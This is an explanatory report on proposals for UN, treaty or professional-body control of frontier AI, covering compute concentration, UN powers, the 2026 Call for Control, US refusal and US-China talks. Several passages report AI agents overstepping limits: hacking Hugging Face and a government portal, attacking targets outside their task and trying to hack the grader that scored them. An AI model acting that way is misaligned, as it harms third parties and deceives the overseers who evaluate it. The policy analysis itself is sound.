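# Should the United Nations or professional bodies control powerful AI? The proposals, the sceptics and the record of comparable institutions

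## What would be handed over, and what it means to trust an institution

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them. The models hold conversations, write software and analyse data, and increasingly they work as agents, carrying out long computer tasks with little human supervision. Since 2023, company heads, governments and researchers have proposed putting such systems under some shared authority. Some want a United Nations agency or a laboratory owned jointly by many states. Others prefer a standing panel of experts or a professional body, meaning an organisation of practitioners that sets standards and may license and discipline its members. Critics reply that such institutions are slow, that great powers block them, that those they regulate end up controlling them, and that an effective one would itself be dangerous.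 Institutions of all these types already exist in other fields, from nuclear power to medicine, and both sides can cite their record.

### Who has control now

Very few organisations can build a frontier model. In 2025 institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models, those in China 35 and those in the rest of the world 13, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Private firms made 91 per cent of them. The same two countries hold most of the compute, the computing power used to train and run AI. The United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15 per cent. The research group Epoch AI dates those shares to May 2025, so they are not recent. Epoch AI later estimated that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned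 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, though they rent part of it to other developers.

Private firms therefore make most of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. The United Nations panel adds that the companies mostly design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. Most states cannot build, inspect or audit the systems they depend on.

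The governments that host these firms are the exception. In mid-2026 the US government used export controls to take the American developer Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone, and two weeks later it allowed about a hundred American institutions to use the model. In the opinion piece *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, Accascina (2026) objected that the White House alone had made both decisions, though they affected people all over the world. Frontier AI therefore already has controllers, and the proposals would move some of their control to a body in which others have a say.

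The usual reason for doing so is that the risks cross borders. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written partly by staff of the developers Google DeepMind and OpenAI, explains how. A person in one country can use a model from another to design a dangerous chemical or attack a power grid, and an accident with a widely used system can do harm far from where it began. National rules may therefore fail to protect even the country that passes them. Competition makes this worse, because a government that expects great advantages from AI will hesitate to slow its own companies. Some of this has already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal cybersecurity test broke into the systems of another organisation, the AI repository Hugging Face, according to the Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently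 trained*.

Risks that cross borders do not by themselves require a world body. If nearly all frontier developers work in the United States and China, good rules in those two countries would address most of the danger at its source. But the other 191 members of the UN would have no say in those rules. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chairs the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, told Kawamori (2026), in *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, that developing countries in particular fear falling behind permanently.

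### Five kinds of power

"Control" can mean anything from issuing a written opinion to holding the keys to a facility. Legal scholars call the transfer of such authority international delegation. *The Concept of International Delegation* (Bradley and Kelley, 2008) defines it as two or more states empowering an international body to decide or act for them, and lists eight types of authority, including legislation, adjudication, and research and advice. For AI, most of the relevant powers fall into five kinds, which can be ranked by how much the party handing them over gives up.

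Advising is the mildest power to give an institution. A dentist tells a patient to eat less sugar, and the patient decides whether to do it. The UN's scientific panel works the same way, with a mandate to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". A government that receives such advice gives up no authority, though it can no longer claim that it wasn't told.

The next task is setting standards, which means writing down how people should make or do a thing. The shape of a wall socket is a standard. A kettle maker faces no legal penalty for ignoring it, but kettles whose plugs don't fit will not sell. Legislators can make a standard compulsory, and then it matters a good deal who wrote it.

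The power to inspect is one means of verification, which is checking, through visits, records or technical means, that a party keeps its commitments. In Britain, the General Pharmaceutical Council registers and inspects pharmacies, according to the Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the health regulators. An AI company under inspection would have to show outsiders its models, test results or compute records. These are trade secrets, and its government may regard some of them as military secrets too.

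Enforcement means punishing a party that has broken a rule, as a court does when it takes away a drunk driver's licence. Bradley and Kelley put monitoring and enforcement under one heading. For AI it is safer to separate them, because an inspector who finds a breach often has to refer it to someone else, who may do nothing.

The last power is ownership. A town that owns its waterworks doesn't need to fine the operator, because its own employees run the pumps. An AI institution with this power would own the models or the computers itself.

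The *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report* used a similar ladder in December 2023. It ranked seven functions by institutional "hardness", from regular assessment at the soft end to compliance at the hard end, and estimated how long governments would need to set up each one. Scientific assessment would take 6 to 12 months, standard-setting and joint research 12 to 24, and enforcement and verification 36. Joint research involves ownership, but it would take less time than enforcement and verification because states can open a shared laboratory without gaining any control over private ones. Ownership is the top of the ladder only if it includes frontier AI.

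Institutions often combine several powers. A licence, for instance, depends on a standard for getting it, some checks that the holder still meets that standard, and the threat of losing it. A proposal's name is also a poor guide to its strength. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) called for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. Despite its formidable name, the agency would collect evidence, support common standards, help governments build expertise and give them a place to share information about risks, but it would not license every model. The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which 22 political leaders had endorsed at its launch in September 2026, went a step further by asking UN members to explore a body that could also enable verification (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

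### How the United Nations works

An international institution is a standing body that states create, with its own staff and rules. The UN is a group of these institutions, so a proposal to "give AI to the UN" means little unless it specifies which one. The United Nations Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the UN, sets out what each of the three relevant institutions can do.

Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly, so Malta's vote counts as much as China's. Decisions on important questions need a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. Within the UN, the Assembly approves the budget, sets each member's share of it and can create subsidiary bodies. It established the scientific panel on AI in 2025. Beyond the UN's internal affairs, it can study, discuss and make recommendations, which governments are free to ignore.

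The Security Council can give orders that all UN members have agreed, in the Charter, to carry out. Once it determines that a threat to the peace exists, it can require them to break off trade, communications and diplomatic relations with the offender, and if that is not enough, it can authorise armed force. Five of its fifteen members are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. A decision of substance needs nine votes, and any one of the permanent members can veto it.

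Two rules in the UN Charter matter for AI. A party to a dispute must abstain from Council votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on sanctions or force, so a permanent member can veto such measures against itself. The Charter also bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", except through the Council's enforcement measures. A data centre in Texas is therefore a domestic matter unless the Council decides that it threatens the peace, and the United States can veto that decision. China has the same protection, and the two countries host nearly all the frontier developers.

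Governments can avoid the Security Council veto by creating a specialised agency, such as the World Health Organization. They found the agency by one agreement and link it to the UN by another. It has its own members, governing board and budget. The General Assembly may examine the administrative part of that budget but can only make recommendations about it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which has inspected nuclear sites since soon after its creation in 1957, has a looser legal tie to the UN but is similarly independent. The UN Charter also provides for the UN to start negotiations for new specialised agencies.

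The founders write the treaty, so they can include whatever they agree on, such as rights of inspection and decisions by majority vote. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and nobody can make the United States or China join.

### Learned societies, licensed professions and self-regulatory organisations

Professional bodies are just as varied. The United Kingdom has about 400 of them, according to slides from NRPSI, a British register of interpreters.

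A learned society brings together people who study or practise a subject. It publishes research, holds meetings and may issue a code of conduct. The Institute of Science and Technology (IST) describes professional associations similarly. Members join at a grade that fits their qualifications, and the association supports them and promotes standards. Neither type of body decides who may work, so a chemist expelled from her society loses some letters after her name but can keep working as a chemist.

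Where the law reserves an occupation, it is an offence to practise without registration and a licence, as legalblog.ie's *Regulated Professions Issues* explains for Ireland. Some laws reserve a job title, such as "architect", and others reserve the work itself. Lester (2016) found in *Self-Regulation in Professional Communities* that the state has commonly handed oversight to the profession, either to its membership association or to a separate regulator, such as the General Medical Council, which practitioners have generally dominated. Professional registers can be very large; the Nursing and Midwifery Council's lists more than 690,000 people.

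A self-regulatory organisation, or SRO, is a private body, funded by an industry, that writes and enforces binding rules, mainly for firms, under a government supervisor. The best-known example is FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. The Professional Standards Councils' *Regulatory Structures* (2021), an Australian guide, also applies the term to professional associations, including the Law Society of New South Wales, to which the government delegates part of the regulation of lawyers. This report uses the term only for industry bodies.

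For AI, the choice between these forms determines who is accountable for a decision. A licence binds the individual engineer, who could lose the right to practise for signing off an unsafe model. An SRO binds the company, which decides whether to train the model at all. Both get their authority from national law, so neither applies abroad unless other countries pass similar laws or agree to recognise its decisions.

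### Four tests of trust

People seldom trust an institution for everything. A University of Cambridge page on trust gives the example of relying on a family doctor for a sore throat but not for a heart attack, and on a bank for a current account but not for life savings. An AI agency should likewise be judged on what it could do reliably, and for whom. The British Academy's *Trust Trustworthiness Transparency* includes a discussion of trust in business, introduced by the philosopher Onora O'Neill, a former president of the academy, that names honesty, competence and reliability as the things to judge. Those three are enough for judging a plumber, but an institution that may one day shut down a company's main product needs a slightly different list. This section applies four tests to all the cases that follow.

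Competence means that the staff understand what they oversee, and see enough of it early enough to make a difference. This is hard to achieve in AI. The United Nations panel observed that most governments, even in rich countries, lack the technical staff to keep up, and solid evidence of a danger may come too late to act on.

An institution is impartial if its findings would be the same whoever they hurt. Institutions commonly lose impartiality through capture, in which a regulator drifts towards serving those it regulates, or the states that fund or staff it. To judge the risk, one can look at who funds the institution, who makes its appointments and where its staff work afterwards. The forty members of the UN panel serve in a personal capacity, which offers some protection but cannot remove every loyalty.

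The third test is whether the body, or someone else, has the power to act on what it finds. An adviser whose warnings a government regularly turns into law does better on this test than an inspectorate that has strong legal rights but can't get into the sites it is meant to inspect.

The last test is restraint, or whether the institution uses its power only for the purpose for which it was given. The UN AI Advisory Body said that the legitimacy of any global institution depends on its own accountability, and called for openness about aims and procedures and for safeguards against conflicts of interest. Other signs of restraint are rights of appeal, published reasons for decisions and a narrow mandate.

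How much each test matters depends on the power being handed over. A panel that only gives advice has little power to abuse, so it deserves no credit for restraint and should be judged mainly on competence and impartiality. For an institution that owned the world's strongest AI, restraint would matter most, because there might be no outsider strong enough to correct it.

The Security Council passes some of these tests and fails others. It has more power than any other international body when its permanent members agree. It would struggle with competence in AI because, as Accascina pointed out, no multilateral body yet has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work. It fails on impartiality by design, since its five permanent members may vote on sanctions against themselves. But their veto also gives the Council a kind of restraint, because no majority can use its powers against a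 state that one of the five is determined to protect.

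## The 2026 proposal for a UN agency and the American refusal

The current proposal for an international AI institution followed a run of security incidents in the summer of 2026. The best known is the July break-in at Hugging Face. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that in this attack a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the "grader", the system that evaluated their performance. The attack injured nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei added that milder incidents of the same kind had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

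Also in July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies sent a letter asking the US government to prepare for international coordination on the pace of automated AI research, in which AI systems help build their successors. The think tank IFP cites the letter in its recommendations to the government.

Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He had seen little point in a slowdown in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He now wanted companies to improve their models more slowly, so that safety work could keep up. Most of his plan concerns outside evaluators and agreements among firms in democracies. The United States and other democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance. Associated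 Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) explained that the aim is to keep companies in China and elsewhere from speeding up while their American rivals hold back.

Amodei also insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he backed restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Chinese leaders would therefore have to accept staying behind as a condition of the slowdown. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and shut the country out of global governance, as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Falcucci, a policy adviser, made a friendlier objection in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*.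 He thought governments would make more progress by discussing what each side stood to lose, and pointed to the Cold War arms talks that Amodei himself had mentioned.

### The Call for Control

On 21 September, during the General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders in New York, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint statement of about a page, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its signatories made one request of companies, one of governments and one of the members of the UN. Unlike Amodei, they did not ask anyone to slow down.

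Under the proposal, companies should write transparent safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and make sure countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. UN member states should consider founding an international body that could set standards, "enable verification" and call governments together when an AI model crosses a capability threshold. A capability threshold is a defined level of AI ability at which extra rules or consultations begin.

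Such an institution would set standards and perhaps inspect, but the signatories did not mention enforcement or ownership. The word "mandatory" is also odd in a request to companies, because a company can promise to test its models but only a government can require it to. The signatories did not ask governments to pass such a law.

The 22 original signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. By 20 November the number of states had risen to 32, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). None of the five permanent members of the Security Council, which include the United States and China, signed the Call at its launch.

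European governments were divided. Germany and the Commission signed at the launch, while France, Britain, Italy and Poland did not. French President Emmanuel Macron has instead promoted his own Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed by late November. Macron argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain access to markets, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The Finnish and Norwegian text includes no such penalty for refusing.

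Stubb told the news outlet Politico that he would prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), inside the UN system. He would not insist on this, however, because he did not want people to reject the institution merely for being part of the UN. The Romanian outlet DCNews, which reported the interview, took this as a reference to President Donald Trump's coolness towards the UN. Støre hoped that the G7 group of rich democracies would take up the subject, as would the G20 group of large economies under Britain's coming presidency, because both are more focused than the UN. The Call allows for these alternatives, since it asks UN member states, rather than the UN itself, to explore an institution. Placing the agency outside the UN would probably make little practical difference, because the founding treaty would settle its powers either way.

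### What the proposal leaves undefined

The Call specifies no thresholds and creates no compulsory testing regime, as the Hindustan Times pointed out. Governments would have to negotiate both. To define a threshold, they would need to agree on an ability, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon, a test for it, and a score that counts as crossing the threshold. They would also have to decide who runs the test. If the developer does, the institution will learn that a model has crossed a threshold only when the developer reports it. The only response in the text is a meeting, with nothing about what states should do once they have met.

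"Enable verification" is just as open to interpretation. It could mean a right to enter a data centre at short notice and examine the computers, or a published method recommended for companies to use on themselves. The evaluators' access should be "sufficient", but nobody has said who would settle a dispute about what is sufficient. The signatories also named no budget, no funder and no penalty for a company or government that refuses to take part.

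Another gap is who would represent each country. A former OECD official and G20 negotiator, writing in IPS Journal, observed that the Basel Committee, which brings together banking supervisors, works because its members do roughly the same job at home. AI has no equivalent, since few countries have an AI ministry and the existing ones cannot investigate or punish companies. She recommended an independent technical body like the one that serves the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, whose members approve assessments of each country by "consensus minus one", so that a single objector cannot block a report. She also wanted compulsory risk registers and an emergency procedure.

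The vagueness probably helped Stubb and Støre gather signatures quickly, because leaders who would disagree about inspectors or fees can still agree to explore an institution. The 32 signatures are therefore weak evidence that these governments would let inspectors into their own companies, and most of them have no frontier developer to inspect.

### The Security Council meeting

Trump spoke to the General Assembly the day after the launch. He dismissed warnings that AI could "kill us all", said the United States led China "by a lot" and promised not to "stifle growth". But he added that the government would monitor the technology and could use existing law enforcement powers. He also asked for official documents to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", because "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to the American outlet MeriTalk. Researchers use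 "superintelligence" only for AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. American statements since September therefore use the word for systems that already exist.

On 23 September the Security Council heard four outside speakers at a high-level meeting on AI. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarised their requests. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared way to report incidents and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. He feared catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of human control.

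Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked for common standards for measuring what frontier models can do and how risky they are. He also wanted fast incident reporting and secure channels for governments, technical experts and critical infrastructure operators to warn each other of new weaknesses. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed common tests for misuse and loss of control, notification of incidents that matter for global security, and systems for states to assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments.

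Clement Delangue spoke as the head of Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked. He suggested making it compulsory to share full agent traces, the records of what an agent did, so that outsiders could learn from an attack. He was the most sceptical of the four about frightening stories. He thought the greatest danger was unequal access to powerful AI, and that more open-source software would help spread control.

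All four wanted better information about incidents. Xinhua did not report that any of them asked for a new agency, though Amodei's verification systems come close to one of the functions in the Call. National governments could do much of the rest by cooperating directly, so the American reply is harder to dismiss as a plain refusal to cooperate.

In reply, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Council that his government "totally rejects" efforts to build a "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence". He accepted international dialogue on new technologies so long as it did not lead to global governance. He said prosperity would come from sovereign nations that adopt the technology, responsible companies that build it and people "who refuse to be ruled by fear". He also said America's elected representatives would regulate for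 Americans, and other countries should do the same for their own people. IPS Journal also quotes him as saying, "You cannot govern a technology you do not understand." He told the Council that the US government was already working with frontier companies to test new capabilities, had set up clearinghouses for information on software vulnerabilities and had clarified how existing law applies to harmful uses.

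The last point is the strongest, given how few technical staff most governments have. But an institution can hire technical staff, and the United States has more of them to lend than any other country. The argument from elected representatives is strong for Americans but weaker for a hospital in Nairobi that an American company's AI agent has hacked, because Kenyans have no vote in Congress and Kenyan law may not reach the company. Kratsios was also rejecting something stronger than the Call proposes. An institution that sets standards and calls meetings is hardly a "global regulator", although a government that dislikes the idea may reasonably suspect that the institution's powers would grow.

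The administration would probably have rejected a more softly worded Call too, since its position predated the Call. In June, Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau had spoken of the "myth of AI global governance" developing at the UN or in a rival organisation that China proposed. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that American officials instead offered "innovation sovereignty", meaning partnerships among free-market countries that let private companies lead. It also reported that more than 20 countries supported the initiative. Trump has also preferred voluntary measures at home, and in September several leading executives signed a White House agreement focused mainly on self-regulation.

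Some critics who want more regulation were unhappy with the Council too. The article in IPS Journal complained that Bengio was the only invited speaker from outside industry. Apart from member states' representatives, the Council heard no women and nobody from civil society or the Global South, although it could have invited the scientific panel's other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa. Because the Council's mandate covers peace and security, and many members warned against intruding on other UN agencies' work, it spent little time discussing discrimination, lost jobs and the effects on young people's mental health. The article said the Council should have considered the Finnish and Norwegian proposal.

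Her complaint about the speakers matters for impartiality because the companies that a future institution would oversee had an early chance to suggest its standards, and experts from poorer countries did not. The narrow mandate is less of an obstacle, because a new agency would not need the Council's approval.

### China's position and the talks with the United States

China did not sign the Call at its launch either, but its leaders use similar language. The Call's signatories want AI to remain "under human direction, oversight and control". During a state visit to Washington two days after the Council meeting, President Xi Jinping said AI must develop under human control, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

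China's premier, Li Qiang, also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, probably to be based in Shanghai. Landau's remark in June was aimed at this body as well as at the UN. China's leaders, then, do not object to international AI institutions in principle. An organisation based in either China or the United States would struggle to convince the other country that its findings were impartial.

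The United States and China have so far made their agreements outside any institution. On 25 September the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, along with a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese State Council confirmed both a day later in nearly the same words, using "AI" instead of "SI". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two versions. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

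A hotline could be useful if, for example, American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company and officials in Beijing needed to know quickly whether somebody had ordered the attack. The Straits Times cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who found it unclear how either government would reassure the other in such a case. In the same article, the investor Stephen Wu raised more basic questions, such as whether the agreement defines an incident and who sits at each end of the line. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thought Trump's confidence in the American lead made him freer to approve talks. But Chan considered an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future.

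Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should take part in any decision to launch a major military operation (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China's official news agency reported that Xi had also urged the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*) or what counts as a major operation. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

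Unlike the Call, these talks include both of the governments that matter most for frontier AI. But they exclude other countries, and so far they have produced no standard or inspection that an outsider could check.

### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November, the UN and Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, which gave smaller countries a say. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, told Goldberg, the host of an international affairs podcast, that 135 countries had mentioned AI in their speeches to the General Assembly in September, up from about 50 in 2025 and three in 2017.

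At the close, Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to "begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". The Brussels Times reported that he wanted it in place by next year, with independent and credible oversight. The framework would cover shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries in putting these into practice. WAM (2026), the Emirati news agency, reported that he wanted countries to use common terms, make their assessments comparable and share what they learn from serious incidents. He did not want every country to have to follow the same model.

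Three days earlier, Gill had said of the framework, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation." Countries would use it to build their own safety systems. The framework is more modest than the institution in the Call, even though the Finnish minister Lulu Ranne said that the summit had heeded the Call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*. It may also be easier to start, because states can adopt common tests without giving an outsider any authority over them. But if the framework binds nobody, the promised independent overseers can examine only the companies and governments that let them in.

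The organisers had planned no negotiated outcome and left military uses of AI off the agenda. The United States planned to send a senior diplomat, and the organisers expected Chinese experts to attend. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* reported that the hosts' closing declaration was a political appeal without firm funding. The declaration set a target of about three billion dollars in initial pledges for a fund to help countries build AI expertise, but named no donors. The newspaper found no evidence of a commitment from Washington or Beijing.

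Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, was more interested in what a small country could do for itself. She agreed that a frontier AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency. She said this should be a condition of the sale. A kill switch would protect a customer without an international inspectorate, but as a small customer Barbados would have little bargaining power alone.

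Other countries have more basic needs. Gill cited World Bank figures showing 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. He also reminded Goldberg that risks arise wherever people use AI without adequate safeguards, not only in the leading laboratories. An agency that monitored only those laboratories would leave much of this need and risk unaddressed.

The discussions can continue in 2027 at the UN's second Global Dialogue on AI Governance in New York in May, at an AI summit hosted by Switzerland in June and at the G20 hosted by Britain in Manchester in December.

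### The next Secretary-General

Guterres will not lead them, because his term ends on 31 December 2026. By 4 December the Security Council had not agreed on a successor. A candidate needs nine votes in the Council and no veto. In the tenth informal poll, on 30 November, the UN trade chief Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica received eleven favourable votes, but two permanent members opposed her, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates, received eight favourable votes, and one permanent member opposed her.

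Rafael Grossi, who runs the IAEA, would bring direct experience of the model Stubb prefers. He had only seven votes in favour and eight against, including three from permanent members, according to Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears*. The foreign minister of Nusseibeh's country signed the Call in September, but that is a poor guide to how Nusseibeh herself would act in office, because the UN Charter forbids a secretary-general to take instructions from any government.

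*The UN must recover Dag Hammarskjöld's sense of purpose*, an opinion piece in the Indian Express, urged the next secretary-general to pursue a short list of enforceable rules. High-risk systems would need safety evaluations, developers would disclose serious incidents, people could reliably identify synthetic media and humans would control any decision to use lethal force. A secretary-general can propose such rules but cannot impose them, and Guterres has struggled to interest governments in his AI agenda. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, told Veja's *Longe de um acordo entre os países, a ONU vive crise* that member states first need to feel that the UN has something valuable to offer on peace and security.

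The Charter has no procedure for a vacancy on 1 January. Some diplomats expect one of the UN's under-secretaries-general to act as caretaker while the Council keeps looking. A caretaker could prepare the May meeting but would be in a weak position to ask the United States and China for independent oversight of their companies.

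## The arguments for international control and the reasons given against it

A UN secretary-general would have to give the United States and China reasons to accept outside oversight of AI. Many of the arguments for and against such oversight are older than AI. Political scientists and economists developed them while studying the UN, the World Bank and nuclear treaties.

### Harms and races

The most common argument for international control is that AI's harms cross borders and most governments lack the legal reach and expertise to protect their citizens alone, so countries need common rules and someone to apply them. Without such rules, Chesterman and Hall, who both worked on the UN's AI Advisory Body, expect most states to import rules and tools they had no say in making. Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026) applies the argument to Africa and the wider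 Global South. Most countries there use frontier models rather than produce them, yet they may suffer more than their share of the fraud, cyberattacks and lost jobs.

Good laws in the United States and China might be enough, but both countries would have to pass them. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* reports that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, already power applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America. American law alone would therefore miss them. The Oxford researcher Trager (2026) reports in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* that the Chinese developer Tencent and several American companies have all found that their agents had hacked the companies' own systems, other businesses or governments. Still, these points show only that the governments hosting the developers must coordinate, which they could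 do directly, without an international body.

The case for a standing institution rests more on the race between the United States and China. Lee describes this race as a prisoner's dilemma in *Why the U.S. and China can't hit the brakes on AI*. Both governments would prefer a mutual slowdown to a race, but each can gain a lead by racing if the other slows down and would fall behind by slowing down if the other races, so both race. Lee, a former president of the South Korean university KAIST, cites Stanford's AI Index, which put the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. With so small a gap, the United States could lose its lead by pausing even briefly.

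A government that can inspect its rival's AI development can slow its own on condition that the rival does the same, and speed up again if the rival cheats. This is why the Mail & Guardian article treats mistrust between Washington and Beijing as a reason for verified standards. Inspection works only if inspectors discover the cheating before the cheater has built a lead it can keep.

In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Andrea Miotti (2026), founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argues that nobody knows how to control AI vastly more capable than people, and that such a system would threaten its makers as much as their enemies. If he is right, no government has an interest in anyone, including itself, building it. Countries that joined his proposed treaty would ban superintelligence at home, check on one another and respond to outsiders with export controls, sanctions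 or intelligence cooperation.

A government that fully accepted Miotti's premise would not want to win the race, so it would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether the winner could control what it had built. The White House still talks of winning, which suggests it thinks the winner could. Lee is more hopeful about Beijing, because China's leaders care about social stability as much as catching up, and an AI system that hacked state institutions would give them a strong reason to accept controls.

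The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* disagrees, arguing that nobody could check China's compliance, so an agreement to slow down would restrain only the United States. It cites as a precedent the Paris climate agreement, under which the United States promised immediate cuts while China's emissions could keep rising until about 2030. This is a serious objection to a deal that rests on promises, but it counts against Miotti's treaty only if inspection is impossible. Lee also suspects the leading companies' motives, since they benefit from rules that raise barriers before latecomers catch up. Governments therefore have a reason not to let those companies draft the rules, though the companies could still be right about the danger.

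### A say for everyone else

Chesterman and Hall also argue on democratic grounds that people should have some say in decisions that change their lives. AI will change schools, hospitals and labour markets in every country, so decisions about it should not belong to a handful of companies or powerful states. They concede that the UN's processes are slow, but every country has a seat there. They see the main conflict as between public authorities and private firms, rather than between East and West, because all governments face a technology that companies developed with little public oversight.

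A seat in a UN body does not guarantee influence. At a UN summit in Geneva in July, an interviewer asked Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, how poorer countries could get more than "a performative seat at the table". Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that the UN launched a commission there whose more than 40 members included heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese firm ZTE, but nobody from civil society or universities. In most UN bodies only governments vote, so a citizen whose government ignores her gains little from its seat. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* argues that voters already know too little about national politics and would know even less about a global authority. The democratic argument therefore supports giving outsiders a hearing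 more strongly than it supports putting the UN in charge.

Supporters can answer that someone already controls frontier AI, and that the present controllers should pass the same tests. Companies are the most competent, but they are hardly impartial because they profit from releasing their models. Chesterman and Hall complain that many companies ask for trust while resisting outside scrutiny and liability for harm. Executives signed an agreement at the White House in September, promising to monitor their own models and have a team check the monitoring. They also accepted outside audits and independent oversight at board level. According to The Indian Express, Trump described these promises as "morally binding", which means the companies can decide whether to keep them.

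A single powerful state is better able to act, as the US government showed when it took Anthropic's model offline, but it answers only to its own citizens. Accascina notes that British and American government institutes already test frontier models before release, through voluntary agreements with the companies, and asks why the other 191 UN members should not have the same assurance.

The weaknesses of companies and governments do not prove that an international agency would do better. In *The UN Wants to Govern AI. It Can Barely Govern Itself*, kolaking uses the economist Friedrich Hayek's "knowledge problem" to argue that it would do worse. On this view, no committee can collect the local, constantly changing knowledge an economy runs on, so entrepreneurs who experiment and learn from small failures will find better uses for AI than planners will. This is a good argument against an agency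 that rations compute or decides which uses of AI are worthwhile. It is weaker against one that tests whether a model can help someone make a virus. The testers need access and technical skill, not knowledge of what millions of people want, and a failure in this area might do serious harm.

### Great powers and weak agreements

Opponents often reply that great powers will never submit to an international authority. Kratsios's speech to the Security Council supports this claim, but two General Assembly votes show that some great powers also oppose much weaker measures. United Nations records show that in February 2026 the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the forty members of the scientific panel. The United States and Paraguay voted against the appointments, although the panel can only give advice. An earlier resolution, which arranged informal exchanges of views in Geneva on military AI,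 passed by 167 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia among the five opposed.

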